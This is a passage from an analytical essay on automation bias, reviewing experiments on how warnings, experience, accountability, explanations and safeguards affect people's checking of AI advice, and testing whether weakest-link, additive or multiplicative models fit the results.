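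The second experiment, with 198 people recruited online, tested a general warning that AI systems are fallible and can be biased. In cases where the AI was wrong, people who read the warning made errors 17% of the time and people who did not read it about 30% of the time, a significant difference. In the third experiment, Vicente and Matute repeated the comparison with 165 people and added 78 who worked without the AI. The error rates were 32% with the warning and 35% without it, and the difference was not significant. Pooling both experiments gives roughly 24% with the warning and 32% without, so a warning of this kind probably helps a little, but not nearly enough to reduce the error rate to the 4% seen in people working without the AI.

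In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, people who had worked with the AI kept making its characteristic error after it was switched off. They did so in 15% of cases if they had read the warning and 24% if they had not, compared with 6% among people who had never used the AI. The difference between the warned and unwarned groups, which is the direct test of the warning, was not significant. Vicente and Matute nevertheless see a clearer benefit from the warning at this stage, because only the unwarned group differed significantly from the people who had never used the AI.

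Ignorance of the machine's errors does not seem to be the main problem in these experiments. In the third one, more than 80% of the people with AI said they had noticed errors, and on average they put its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. Even the students in the first experiment who had read nothing about accuracy estimated the error rate fairly well, yet they followed the wrong verdicts most often. Telling people that the machine is sometimes wrong adds little to what they would soon discover, and doesn't help them decide which verdicts to doubt.

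Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to supply that missing information in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They had 72 doctors, again all trained in using AI, diagnose six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One randomly assigned group also saw a note on ChatGPT's accuracy in benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. The researchers derived the rating from three language models of different families. The group that saw the note and ratings scored 7.6 points higher than the other (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

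The trial tested the note and the rating together, so it can't show which of them helped. Besides warning doctors, the rating gives them information about whether a particular recommendation is right. A doctor who rejects whatever the light marks in red may therefore score higher without verifying anything, by relying on three other machines instead of the first. Cases in which the light is wrong would help to show whether doctors are verifying recommendations or following the light.

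### Experience

Researchers cannot assign experience at random, so they always have to compare people who already differ in it. In a 2023 study, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, each with a category supposedly suggested by an AI. The researchers deliberately made some suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, all three experience groups gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, correct ratings fell to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists, 24.8% among the moderately experienced and 45.5% among the most experienced.

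These effects are larger than any in the trials with doctors and language models. The researchers varied whether the suggestion was right, so the drop from 80% is good evidence that the suggestions influenced the ratings. The difference between 19.8% and 45.5% is harder to interpret. Experienced radiologists may defer less to a machine, or they may defer just as readily when they are unsure but be unsure less often. These explanations are difficult to separate without ratings from the same radiologists working unaided. The most experienced group also had only five radiologists.

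In *Automation bias*, a review of 74 studies selected from 13,821 papers, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) had already reported a role for experience. They distinguished experience with the task from experience with decision aids. The distinction is useful because the two could have opposite effects. A radiologist with 20 years of practice can recognise more errors, but someone who has used a reliable aid for 20 months may have stopped looking for them.

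*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree more often with wrong AI output. However, experience protects only partially at best. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. Van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, cites recent reviews in which automation bias also affected highly experienced practitioners.

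Experience also combines ability and willingness, the two parts of the user factor that Hondrich and Ruschemeier's wording leaves unclear. Sánchez notes that knowledge gaps contribute to diagnostic failures about as much as cognitive biases do, and that interventions aimed only at removing bias have had inconsistent results. If so, a warning may make a junior radiologist more willing to question a suggestion without giving them the knowledge to replace it with a better one.

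### Accountability, workload and time pressure

In the main experiment on accountability, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had students carry out simulated flight tasks with an automated aid. They told some students that they would have to justify their performance, and varied which aspect they had to justify. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias, making fewer omission and commission errors. Because it matters what people are accountable for, an office that holds caseworkers accountable for the number of files they close shouldn't expect the same benefit.

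*Check the box! How to deal with automation bias* describes a milder intervention, in an experiment on selecting job applicants with an AI's help. The researchers reminded 32 participants that they were responsible for the decision, gave another 33 information about system errors, and used 28 as controls. They recorded how thoroughly people explored the data. In the first task, participants who received the reminder spent an average of 55 seconds on one set of detailed pages, compared with 48 for the controls, a small difference given how much individuals varied. Those who had read about system errors spent 74 seconds there and made 22 clicks, compared with about 12 clicks for the controls.

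The reminder of responsibility may have had less effect than Skitka and colleagues' instructions because being responsible for a decision differs from expecting to answer questions about it. The setting, the machine and the outcome also differed, so the two experiments don't contradict each other. The participants who knew about system errors spent more time than the controls on the detailed pages but only about half as long on another part of the same data, so whether they verified more overall depends on which pages count as verification.

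The evidence on workload is mixed. Lyell and Coiera's review concluded that automation bias seems to rise with cognitive load, and suggested that designers reduce that load. But in the prescribing experiment, Lyell and colleagues found that neither complexity nor interruptions affected the bias. Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi cite a further analysis of the students in that experiment, in which those who made omission errors with faulty alerts reported lower load than those who did not. The analysis measured load after the fact, so the most likely explanation is that these students found the work easy because they had left the checking to the software.

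The same ambiguity affects any study that asks people how hard they worked. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes an experiment by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians assessed difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. They felt less burdened and more confident with the AI, even when they had changed a right answer to a wrong one. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases. Reducing load is sensible if it frees attention for checking, but an aid can also reduce load by making checking feel unnecessary.

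Time pressure is the context factor people mention most readily, but the evidence for it here is the thinnest. Goddard and colleagues listed time constraints, with workload and task complexity, among the environmental conditions that influence automation bias. In 2026, *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* and van Zyl both repeated that the bias is worse under time pressure, but each took the claim from other authors and gave no effect size. The claim is plausible, since a person with no time cannot check anything, but it doesn't establish how much an extra minute helps. Qazi and colleagues' first trial could not measure this either, because every doctor had the same 75 minutes.

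### The effects compared

The sizes in the table can't be compared because the studies used different tasks and outcomes. For example, a gap of 16 points in Yan's classroom scenarios can't be read as twice as important as a gap of 8 points in a doctor's diagnostic score.

| Factor | Study | Manipulated or measured | Direction and size |
|---|---|---|---|
| System: steps in the check | Lyell and Coiera | Measured across studies | More bias in tasks with more steps; no common effect size |
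| System: errors in the advice | Qazi and colleagues, first trial | Manipulated | Diagnostic score 14.0 points lower |
| System: judgment before advice | Yan | Manipulated | 16.2 points more correct answers with misleading advice; no significant difference with correct advice |
| User: failures during training | Bahner and colleagues | Manipulated | More checking |
| User: warnings | Vicente and Matute | Manipulated | About 16, 12 and 3 points fewer errors in three experiments; the last not significant |
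| User: accuracy note and case ratings | Qazi and colleagues, second trial | Manipulated | Diagnostic score 7.6 points higher |
| User: experience | Dratsch and colleagues | Measured | 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5% correct with wrong advice, from least to most experienced |
| Context: accountability | Skitka and colleagues | Manipulated | Less bias if accountable for overall performance or accuracy |
| Context: reminder of responsibility | *Check the box!* | Manipulated | Little difference in checking |
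| Context: interruptions | Lyell and colleagues | Manipulated | No effect on the bias |
| Context: time pressure | Reviews that van Zyl cites | Second-hand | More bias; no effect size |

The context factors have the weakest evidence. Their clearest positive result comes from a flight simulation with students in 2000, and more recent manipulations had little or no effect. Support for the claim about time pressure comes from repetition rather than evidence. The work from 2025 and 2026 has mainly strengthened the case that wrong advice harms even trained users and that the order of judgment and advice matters, and it has made warnings look less dependable. It has done little to establish how much time a person needs for a check, which the benefits office with two minutes per file would most need to know.

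## What a single-factor effect can prove

Several of these experiments changed a single factor and found a change in automation bias. Hondrich and Ruschemeier cite such results to support the claim that the lowest factor limits verification, but the rival rules predict them more directly. Under a weighted sum or a product, improving any factor normally helps everybody. Only the minimum rule predicts that most improvements have no effect. Under that rule, if a caseworker scores 0.4 for the system, 0.8 for skill and 0.8 for time, only better software helps. If everyone in the experiments had this profile, and improving each of the three factors on its own helped, the results would refute the weakest-link rule.

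Experiments that make a factor worse are even less informative, because any factor becomes the limiting one if it falls far enough. Under the minimum, cutting this caseworker's time score from 0.8 to 0.2 lowers verifiability from 0.4 to 0.2, but the sum and the product also predict a loss.

### When people have different limiting factors

Hondrich and Ruschemeier could reply that people differ. One caseworker lacks time and another lacks skill, so each improvement helps somebody, and an experiment measures the average effect. This is a good reply, and a small example shows how much it can explain. In the example, three groups of equal size have scores for system, skill and time of (0.4, 0.8, 0.8), (0.8, 0.4, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.8, 0.4), and one or more factors rise by 0.2 for everyone.

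| Factors raised by 0.2 | Mean result under the minimum | Under the plain average | Under the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.400 | 0.667 | 0.256 |
| Any one | 0.467 | 0.733 | 0.341 |
| Any two | 0.533 | 0.800 | 0.453 |
| All three | 0.600 | 0.867 | 0.600 |

Under the minimum rule, better software lifts the first group from 0.4 to 0.6 and does nothing for the other two, so the mean gain is 0.067. Under the plain average, everyone gains 0.067. Two improvements add 0.133 and three add 0.2 under both rules. A factorial experiment, which tries every combination of the improvements, would show three separate effects and no interaction in either case. Researchers who looked only at the mean for each combination would probably conclude that the factors' effects are additive, even if nobody could make up for a weakness in one factor with strength in another.

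The starting values in the table differ, but they help only someone who already knows the profiles. The match also doesn't require groups of equal size. If time is the limiting factor for half the people, the system for a quarter and skill for a quarter, the minimum gives the same mean gains as a weighted sum with weights of ½, ¼ and ¼, as long as each person's lowest factor is still the lowest after the improvement.

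Looking at individual gains instead of means would help a little in telling the two models apart. The minimum implies that better software gives a third of the people a gain of 0.2 and the rest nothing, while the plain average implies a small gain for everyone. However, a weighted sum with different weights for each person could produce the same uneven gains. Someone might benefit greatly from better software because their work depends more on it, not because software is their weakest point.

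The results differ if everybody has the profile (0.4, 0.4, 0.8), with poor software, little skill and plenty of time. Under the minimum, better software alone leaves the result at 0.4, and so does training alone, but the two together raise it to 0.6. Under the average, each adds 0.067 and both together add 0.133. If the weakest-link rule were true, separate experiments on software and training would find no effect in this population, and an office that relied on them would give up on the only combination that works.

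The minimum model is compatible with effects for all three factors, for some of them or for none, depending on who takes part. Effects for all three are therefore no reason to think the model is right. If it were already known to be right, they would show that the participants did not all share one limiting factor.

### Why null results do not refute the claim

The same flexibility protects the claim from failed interventions. Suppose a benefits office trains its staff and they catch no more errors. A defender can say that time was the limiting factor. If more time doesn't help either, the defender can blame the software or suggest that two factors tie for lowest. The weakest-link rule allows each explanation. But if the training had worked, the defender could have counted that as support too, by saying that skill was the limiting factor.

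The prescribing experiment could not have counted against the minimum rule, because nobody had scored the factors in advance. It found that interruptions had no effect, which fits the rule if some other factor was the weakest. An effect would also have fitted, if working conditions had been the weakest factor.

A single-factor effect is a better test of the minimum model when all the factors are measured beforehand. If those scores show that time is the lowest factor by a wide margin, the model predicts no benefit from training, and a clear benefit would refute it. A null result would be mild support, provided that the training really improved skill and the experiment was large enough to detect a modest effect. A nonsignificant difference, like the 3 points in Vicente and Matute's last experiment on warnings, is not good evidence that the effect is zero.

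### How the scale creates and removes interactions

Interactions seem to be a better clue, because the minimum produces a strong one in the population at (0.4, 0.4, 0.8) and the sum produces none, but an interaction can depend on the units of the outcome. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give the example of a 100-kilometre drive. Going from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while going from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14, even though the increase in speed is the same.

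Loftus (1978) worked out the consequences for memory research in *On interpretation of interactions*. He argued that the share of correct answers interests psychologists only because it reflects something they can't observe, such as the quality of the stored information. They usually know that better information produces more correct answers, but not the shape of the curve that connects the two. An interaction in the share of correct answers may persist, disappear or reverse in the underlying quantity, depending on that curve.

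Detection rates behave in the same way. Suppose that extra time raises the rate from 10% to 30% for beginners and from 50% to 80% for experts. In percentage points, time helps the experts more (30 against 20). As a ratio, it helps the beginners more, because their rate triples while the experts' rises by 60%. In odds, the ratio of errors caught to errors missed, both groups improve about fourfold. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, a paper on testing interactions, warns that this problem can arise with outcomes that have only two values, such as caught or missed, and with scales on which people score near the top or the bottom.

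Whether results are reported as percentages or odds may not matter to a benefits office. It wants to catch errors, and catching 30 more in a hundred is better than catching 20 more, whatever the underlying psychology. But a general claim about how skill and time combine should not depend on which scale a researcher uses.

The power means are a family of formulas that runs from the average to the minimum. For the harmonic mean, 1/V is the average of 1/s, 1/u and 1/c, so the factors add up once the outcome is expressed as 1/V. The factors also add up for every other power mean except the minimum itself, using log V for the geometric mean and V raised to the power p for the rest. This is true even of power means that allow almost no compensation, so an interaction that disappears on a suitable scale doesn't show that the factors make up for one another to any useful degree. *The monotonic linear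 model* (2024) offers a statistical test for whether some rescaling removes an interaction, but rules as different as the average and a near-minimum would both pass it.

Two patterns survive every rescaling that preserves order. One is a crossover, in which a change helps in one condition and harms in another. Hondrich and Ruschemeier cite a meta-analysis with a result close to this. In it, people did better on easy tasks when they had to account for their process, and on difficult tasks when they had to account for the outcome. If each kind of accountability has a single context score, no minimum, product or sum with positive weights can produce a crossover, because raising a score never lowers the result in these formulas.

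The other pattern is a complete absence of effect. If training does nothing for people who lack time, it does nothing whether the results are expressed as percentages, ratios or odds. The strict minimum predicts this pattern, and this is the prediction to test. Loftus counted such patterns among the interpretable ones, but Wagenmakers and colleagues call them "borderline nonremovable", because a researcher has to show that the effect is zero, which an ordinary significance test can't do. They recommend Bayesian methods, which can weigh evidence in favour of no effect, though they note that even some Bayesians hesitate to assign a probability to an exact zero.

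They also warn against conditions that are too hard. If caseworkers have ten seconds per file, everyone will miss everything, and training will seem useless under any rule. They found 66 significant interactions between two factors with two levels each in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging*, only four of which were true crossovers. When they showed examples of each type to 100 psychology students and academics, only four people recognised that a change of scale could remove the interaction.

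### A bottleneck model of knowledge sharing

*How motivation, opportunity, and ability drive knowledge sharing*, by Siemsen, Roth and Balasubramanian, directly tests a minimum model against alternatives for a different activity, employees sharing what they know with colleagues. The usual model multiplies motivation, opportunity and ability, so that each amplifies the others. In the paper's constraining-factor model, the scarcest of the three determines how much sharing takes place. This model fitted the data better than the multiplicative one. According to a research brief in *Academy of Management Perspectives* (2008), it also fitted better than a linear combination of the factors and a mixture of all three models.

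These factors are similar to those in verification. Motivation and ability make up the user factor, and opportunity, which Siemsen and colleagues measured as available time, is a context factor. When employees lacked time, neither motivation nor ability affected how much knowledge they shared. If the same holds for checking, training would not improve checking at the benefits office, where staff have two minutes per file.

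This is the best evidence for a weakest-link rule in something people do at work, and better than anything Hondrich and Ruschemeier cite. But sharing knowledge is largely voluntary, so a busy employee can skip it, whereas a caseworker has to decide each file and may check it only partially. Comparing employees who already differ in motivation and time also allows other explanations, such as managers giving more time to the people who share most. Finally, the best of the four models may not be the right one, since a power mean close to the minimum might have fitted equally well and would allow some compensation.

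The multiplicative model also has support. Reinholt and colleagues studied 705 employees of a consultancy and found that they acquired and provided the most knowledge when they had a central position in the firm's network, were motivated and had the ability to share. They reported this as an interaction of all three factors. But a minimum model also predicts the best results when all three are high. If researchers score each factor only as low (0) or high (1), the product and the minimum are always equal, because both are 1 when all the factors are high and 0 otherwise. Researchers need people with intermediate scores to tell the two models apart.

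### Necessary condition analysis

Another method, necessary condition analysis, identifies limits instead of average effects. The management scholar Jan Dul launched it in 2016, and hundreds of articles have since used it. Dul (2026) explains its central idea in *Necessary Condition Analysis (NCA)*: an outcome cannot occur without a necessary condition, and no other factor can compensate for its absence. A university that requires a school diploma won't admit a student without one, however motivated the student is. Dul adds that a certain level of X may be necessary for a certain level of Y.

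To apply the method, a researcher plots every case with X on the horizontal axis and Y on the vertical axis. If a low X rules out a high Y, the upper-left corner stays empty. The researcher then draws a ceiling along the top of the points. The effect size is the empty area above the ceiling divided by the area of the rectangle that the data span. *Predicting the Significance of Necessity* (Sorjonen and Melin, 2019) gives an example in which the empty corner covers 21 of 64 squares, so the effect size is 21/64 = 0.328. By the method's conventions, an effect between 0.1 and 0.3 is medium and one between 0.3 and 0.5 is large.

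For verification, X could be the system score s and Y the verifiability V. Under both the minimum and the product, V never exceeds s, so the area above the diagonal is empty. If the data cover all combinations of scores from 0 to 1, the effect size is 0.5 in both cases, so the method can't distinguish between them.

The plain average also passes the test, though less obviously. If V is the average of the three scores, the highest possible V for a given s is (s + 2)/3, reached with perfect skill and ample time. The empty area above this line is one sixth of the square, an effect size of 0.17. Nobody can reach a V of 0.9 with a system score below 0.7, so a score of 0.7 is necessary for that result in Dul's sense. Yet below the ceiling, skill makes up for bad software at a fixed rate. Evidence that a factor is necessary for a high score is therefore compatible with a fully compensatory rule.

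A more basic criticism is that the corner can be empty for reasons unrelated to necessity. Sorjonen, Wikström Alex and Melin (2017), in *Necessity as a Function of Skewness*, simulated 245,000 data sets of unrelated X and Y. Large effects still appeared when most values of X were high and most values of Y were low, because few cases could then fall in the upper-left corner. Dul and others responded with a test that repeatedly shuffles the pairing of X and Y and checks whether the real corner is emptier than the shuffled ones. This addresses the problem of unrelated variables, but Sorjonen and Melin pointed out that the test also gives significant results when X and Y are merely correlated.

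The defenders answer, in *Publications about misinterpretations and critique on NCA*, a page from ERIM, the Rotterdam institute that hosts the method, that no test of a null hypothesis can establish one particular alternative. They require theoretical support and a minimum effect size, for example 0.1, as well as significance. The statistical point is fair, but the conclusion then depends mostly on the theory, which is what a test of the weakest-link rule is supposed to examine.

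Sorjonen and Melin have since proposed a stricter comparison. They simulate 1,000 data sets with the same size and correlation as the real one, and check whether the observed effect exceeds the range that the correlation alone produces. In *Adding some rigor to Necessary Condition Analysis*, 20 of 25 published effects did not exceed that range. In *Questionable necessity effects on suicidal ideation*, Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026) applied the check to a paper co-written by Dul that analyzed data from 340 people. That paper had reported effects of 0.26 and 0.22 for two supposedly necessary conditions. Both fall within the ranges that the correlations alone would produce, which are 0.23 to 0.43 and 0.16 to 0.37.

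If a result falls inside the range, the empty corner adds no evidence beyond the correlation. The condition may still be necessary, since a real limit also produces a correlation. Dul himself concedes that the evidence in many applications is not always convincing. The method may be more useful for showing that a condition is not necessary. One caseworker with very little time and a high detection rate, both measured well, would show without any simulation that time is not a strict limit.

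### An experiment that could decide

A better test would first measure each person's profile across all three factors, then choose at random whether to improve the lowest factor or another one. Each factor's score could again be the detection rate people reach when the other two factors are as good as possible. On this scale, caseworkers in the same office differ only in skill, so the experiment would need several offices with different shortages.

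The researchers would then randomly assign each caseworker to have their lowest factor raised by 0.2, another factor raised by 0.2, or no factor changed. For a caseworker who scores 0.4 on one factor and 0.8 on the other two, the rules predict the following gains.

| Rule | Lowest factor improved | Another factor improved |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| Product | 0.128 | 0.064 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.120 | 0.032 |
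| Minimum | 0.200 | 0 |

The important comparison is between the two columns, which do not differ under the average but have a ratio of two to one under the product and almost four to one under the harmonic mean. Under the minimum, the second column is zero and would remain zero on any scale.

Errors in the profiles would make this pattern less clear. Suppose the researchers misidentify the lowest factor for a fifth of the people, and pick the "other" factor at random from the remaining two. Under the minimum, the mean gains would then be about 0.16 for the factor identified as lowest and 0.02 for the other, instead of 0.20 and 0. This result would still be easy to distinguish from the average, but very hard to distinguish from the harmonic mean, which gives 0.032 before such errors.

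The experiment would also need roughly 4,600 machine errors per group, such as 230 people checking 20 each, to estimate a gain to within 2 percentage points, even ignoring differences between people. The researchers should measure the profiles again afterwards, because an intervention such as a better explanation may change more than one factor.

A variant that needs fewer resources would give caseworkers who are short of time more and more minutes. Extra minutes eventually stop helping anyone, so a plateau alone would prove little, but the minimum model also predicts where the plateau should occur. A caseworker with scores of 0.7 for software, 0.9 for skill and 0.4 for time should improve until the detection rate reaches 0.7 and then stop. Given the same amount of time, experts with the best software should still be catching more errors with every added minute.

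## Experiments that change two factors together

An experiment that crosses two factors shows what each improvement does with and without the other, and the rival rules predict different results. If the factors add up, an improvement prevents the same number of errors whether or not the other is in place. If they act as independent layers, each improvement removes a fixed share of the remaining errors, so it prevents fewer when the other has already removed some. Under the weakest-link rule, at most one of the two can help on its own. In group averages, this last prediction holds only if everyone has the same limiting factor, since otherwise each improvement can help different people.

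### Two safeguards for AI-written research

The numbers easiest to compare with these predictions come from an experiment on automated economics. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, had a language model propose research questions, criticise research designs and draft papers. Their system adds two safeguards. Fixed code, rather than code the model writes, prepares the data and runs the statistics, and a researcher must approve the question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and the publication. In the main experiment, 16% of 100 runs with both safeguards had a critical failure, compared with 72% of 100 runs without them. Critical failures included invented references and questions that the data could not answer.

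To find out what each safeguard contributed, Zhu and colleagues did 80 more runs on two Chinese surveys, switching the human approvals and the fixed code on and off separately. Each of the four combinations had 20 runs.

| Safeguards | Observed failure rate | Sum | Independent layers | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Human approval only | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
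| Fixed code only | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.225 | Below 0.70 |

The sum and independent-layers columns use the first three rates from the data to predict the fourth. Human approval alone lowers the failure rate by 0.25 and fixed code alone lowers it by 0.35, so the sum predicts a rate of 0.70 − 0.25 − 0.35 = 0.10 with both. For independent layers, approval lets through 0.45/0.70 = 64% of failures and fixed code lets through half, which gives 0.70 × 0.64 × 0.50 = 0.225. The weakest-link column assumes that the two safeguards are equally lacking at the start, so adding only one does not change the failure rate.

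The independent-layers model fits best, predicting 4.5 failures in 20 runs against the four observed. But 20 runs are too few to rule out the sum, because four or more failures would occur about 13% of the time even if the true rate with both safeguards were exactly the 0.10 it predicts. The weakest-link rule fits worst, because each safeguard seems to have helped alone. The rule could still hold if the missing fixed code was the limiting factor, since then only human approval should have been useless alone. Approval alone reduced the failures from 14 to 9, but if it had no effect, chance would still produce a difference at least that large about one time in five.

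The two safeguards in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, human approval and fixed code, acted as substitutes, since each prevented more failures when the other was absent. Human approval prevented 25 failures per hundred runs without fixed code but only 15 with it. Fixed code prevented 35 without human approval and 25 with it. Zhu and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent with complementarity because removing both safeguards raised the failure rate by 0.50, more than the sum of removing each alone (0.15 + 0.25 = 0.40). However, complementarity normally means that each safeguard is worth more when the other is present. Here, removing only one did limited damage because the other partly covered for it.

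The choice of scale can also reverse this conclusion. As a share of the remaining failures, human approval removed 36% without fixed code and 43% with it, which looks like weak complementarity. Neither pattern is reliable, because the interaction is 10 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −30 to 50. Zhu and colleagues therefore call it exploratory. Narrowing the margin of error to ±10 points would take about 325 runs per combination. The computing would cost only $1,000 to $2,000 at the prices they report, but their method would also require three experts to assess each of the 1,300 runs.

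The failure rate can also overstate how well the human check works. Zhu and colleagues counted a run as a success when the researcher refused to approve a flawed study for publication, because the flaw went no further. A researcher who refused every study would have a failure rate of zero, because the measure ignores false overrides, which here would be sound studies that the researcher blocked.

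Fixed code reduces the machine's errors and human approval checks what remains, so the experiment concerns how a machine and a check combine. The two safeguards therefore do not correspond to the system, user and context factors either. The formula for a machine and an independent check roughly predicts the results. How time, skill and software combine within the check is a separate question, and Zhu and colleagues did not record how long the researchers spent on their decisions or what they looked at.

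### Warnings and summaries in hiring

The experiment on selecting job applicants in *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) crossed a user factor, the instructions participants read, with a system factor, how far the software condensed its data. Some participants read about system errors and others about their responsibility. Some saw a single matching score for each applicant, while others saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. Three kinds of instruction and two displays made six conditions for 93 people, most of them psychology students.

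If the effects of instructions and displays add, reading about errors should increase checking by the same amount with either display. If they multiply, it should increase checking more with the display that makes checking easier. If checking depends only on the weaker factor, as in the minimum model, reading about errors should help only where the user is the limiting factor, which might be with both displays, one or neither. Kupfer and colleagues found no significant interaction, which is consistent with the additive model but only weak evidence for it.

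One reason is that the display barely affected checking. In the first task, people with the single score spent 106 seconds on the overview page, compared with 181 for people with the three ratings. But both groups could open the same detailed pages, where they could find the planted errors, and they did not differ significantly in how much they used those pages. If one factor has no effect, an experiment can't show how it combines with another.

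The sample was also too small. Kupfer and colleagues calculated that 90 participants would be enough to detect medium effects, which they put at 0.4 standard deviations. That looks optimistic even for the effect of the instructions alone, because comparing two groups of about 31 people gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.7 standard deviations. The test of the interaction had only about 15 people in each condition. If reading about errors raised checking by 0.4 standard deviations on average, and the whole gain came from people with one of the two displays, the experiment would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting even an interaction this extreme.

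More checking did not lead to better decisions either. In the first task, people who had read about errors chose an average of 4.4 of the five suitable applicants, compared with 4.1 for the controls. In the second, the figures were 4.4 and 4.5. Neither difference was significant, but scores this high left little room for improvement. In the second task, the only significant increases in checking were in transcripts of a chatbot's conversations with applicants, which did not reveal the planted errors. People who used the detailed pages more did choose more suitable applicants (correlations between 0.28 and 0.49), but perhaps partly because careful people do both.

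Reading about responsibility had no significant effect on checking, even though the text cited the European data protection law, told participants they were obliged to verify the software's assessment, and told them they would be asked about their reasoning afterwards.

### Explanations in easy and hard mazes

A drawn path makes a machine's answer to a maze easy to check, as in Fok and Weld's example. Whether people use the path may depend on how much work it saves them. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They used mazes with 10, 25 or 50 squares along each side and four possible exits, and a simulated AI that named the right exit 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's answer. Others also saw its path highlighted, and whenever the answer was wrong, the path went through a wall.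 They measured overreliance, the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accepted.

In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes but made no clear difference in the other two sizes. Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute this to the effort the path saves. Solving a small maze takes about as little effort as tracing the path, so the path doesn't make checking easier. In a large maze, tracing the path takes much less effort than solving the maze.

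Their other studies changed how much effort it took to use the explanation. Written directions ("left, up, right" and so on) led to more overreliance than the highlighted path in both medium and large mazes, and people who had them did no better than people with no explanation. In another version, the software coloured the rest of the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong answer, so overreliance can apparently fall to zero when the error is obvious enough.

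The result for large mazes, where a good explanation made up for a difficult task, can fit the weakest-link rule if maze size and explanations belong to the same factor. Hondrich and Ruschemeier would assign both to the system factor, because both affect the number of steps in a check. On this reading, the system may already score higher in a small maze than the person's willingness to check, so a better explanation adds nothing. In a large maze, the system is the weakest factor, and showing the path raises its score.

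Independent layers can also explain this result. If the path removes a fixed share of the errors people accept, it prevents more errors where people accept more. The researchers kept only small mazes that all six people in a pre-test could solve, so there may have been few accepted errors to prevent. The additive model fits worst because it predicts the same reduction in every maze.

The effect may not have varied with maze size. On the scale of the statistical model, the path reduced overreliance by 0.2 in small mazes (95% interval −1.7 to 2.2), 0.9 in medium ones (−0.3 to 2.1) and 1.7 in large ones (0.9 to 2.8). A constant effect of about 1.3 lies within all three intervals, so a clear effect in large mazes and unclear effects in small and medium ones don't establish that the effects differ.

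The fourth study came closer to testing separate factors. It crossed the highlighted path with a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents for each large maze solved. The path makes the system easier to check, and the larger bonus gives the person a reason to check it. Both reduced overreliance among the 114 participants. Under the weakest-link rule, if the system was the limiting factor for everyone, the larger bonus should have helped only people who had the path. The study's two hypotheses were about the average effects of the bonus and the path, which can't confirm or refute that prediction.

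### Later experiments with other tasks

No direct replication of the maze studies seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Experiments from those years have crossed explanations or bonuses with other factors in different tasks, and their results are less encouraging.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports an experiment on tutoring decisions, with both tutors and people recruited online, that crossed two additions to an AI's suggestion: highlighting within the text and a written line of reasoning. The written reasoning significantly increased overreliance, highlighting had no significant effect, and there was no significant interaction between them (p = 0.79). An additive model predicts no interaction, but as with the displays in the hiring experiment, one of the two factors had no measurable effect.

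Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. They varied whether people also saw the AI's separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications, and whether people saw written explanations. The AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two verdicts agreed, so agreement was no reason to trust it more. But people who saw the verdicts agree followed the advice more often, whether or not it was right. Seeing the verdicts disagree did not change people's decisions.

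Explanations did not change the effect of showing separate verdicts, so the two again look additive. Explanations led people to follow the AI more often and improved their accuracy, but did not make them better at telling right advice from wrong. Accuracy can improve without better checking. For example, if an AI is right three times in four, following it more often helps anyone who would otherwise be right less often than that. If only accuracy had been measured, this could have been mistaken for an improvement in verification.

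*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these experiments, had 2,784 people review greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. It crossed three factors: whether people could earn a bonus for good performance, whether they had to correct the errors they flagged, and whether the first three suggestions were right. Unlike in the mazes, the bonus had no consistent effect. Having to correct flagged errors made people more likely to accept wrong suggestions. This fits the idea that people weigh effort against benefit, since flagging an error now meant extra work. It also shows that a check depends on what happens after someone notices an error. An office that requires a long form for every disagreement with its software can expect fewer disagreements, even if the software and staff stay the same.

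### Improvements that make checking worse

Under all three rules, improving one factor never lowers the whole, so explanations that worsen automation bias conflict with them. Hondrich and Ruschemeier discuss such explanations right after claiming that the weakest factor limits verification, and they describe the harm as an interaction between system and user. The tutoring experiment is a newer example. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, also notes that studies have often found that explanations cause overreliance.

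This harm can appear in the formulas only as a drop in another score. For example, an explanation might raise the system score from 0.5 to 0.7 but lower the user score from 0.6 to 0.4, while the context score stays at 0.8. The minimum then falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the product falls from 0.24 to 0.22, and the average stays the same. But none of the three rules predicts how much an explanation will lower the user score.

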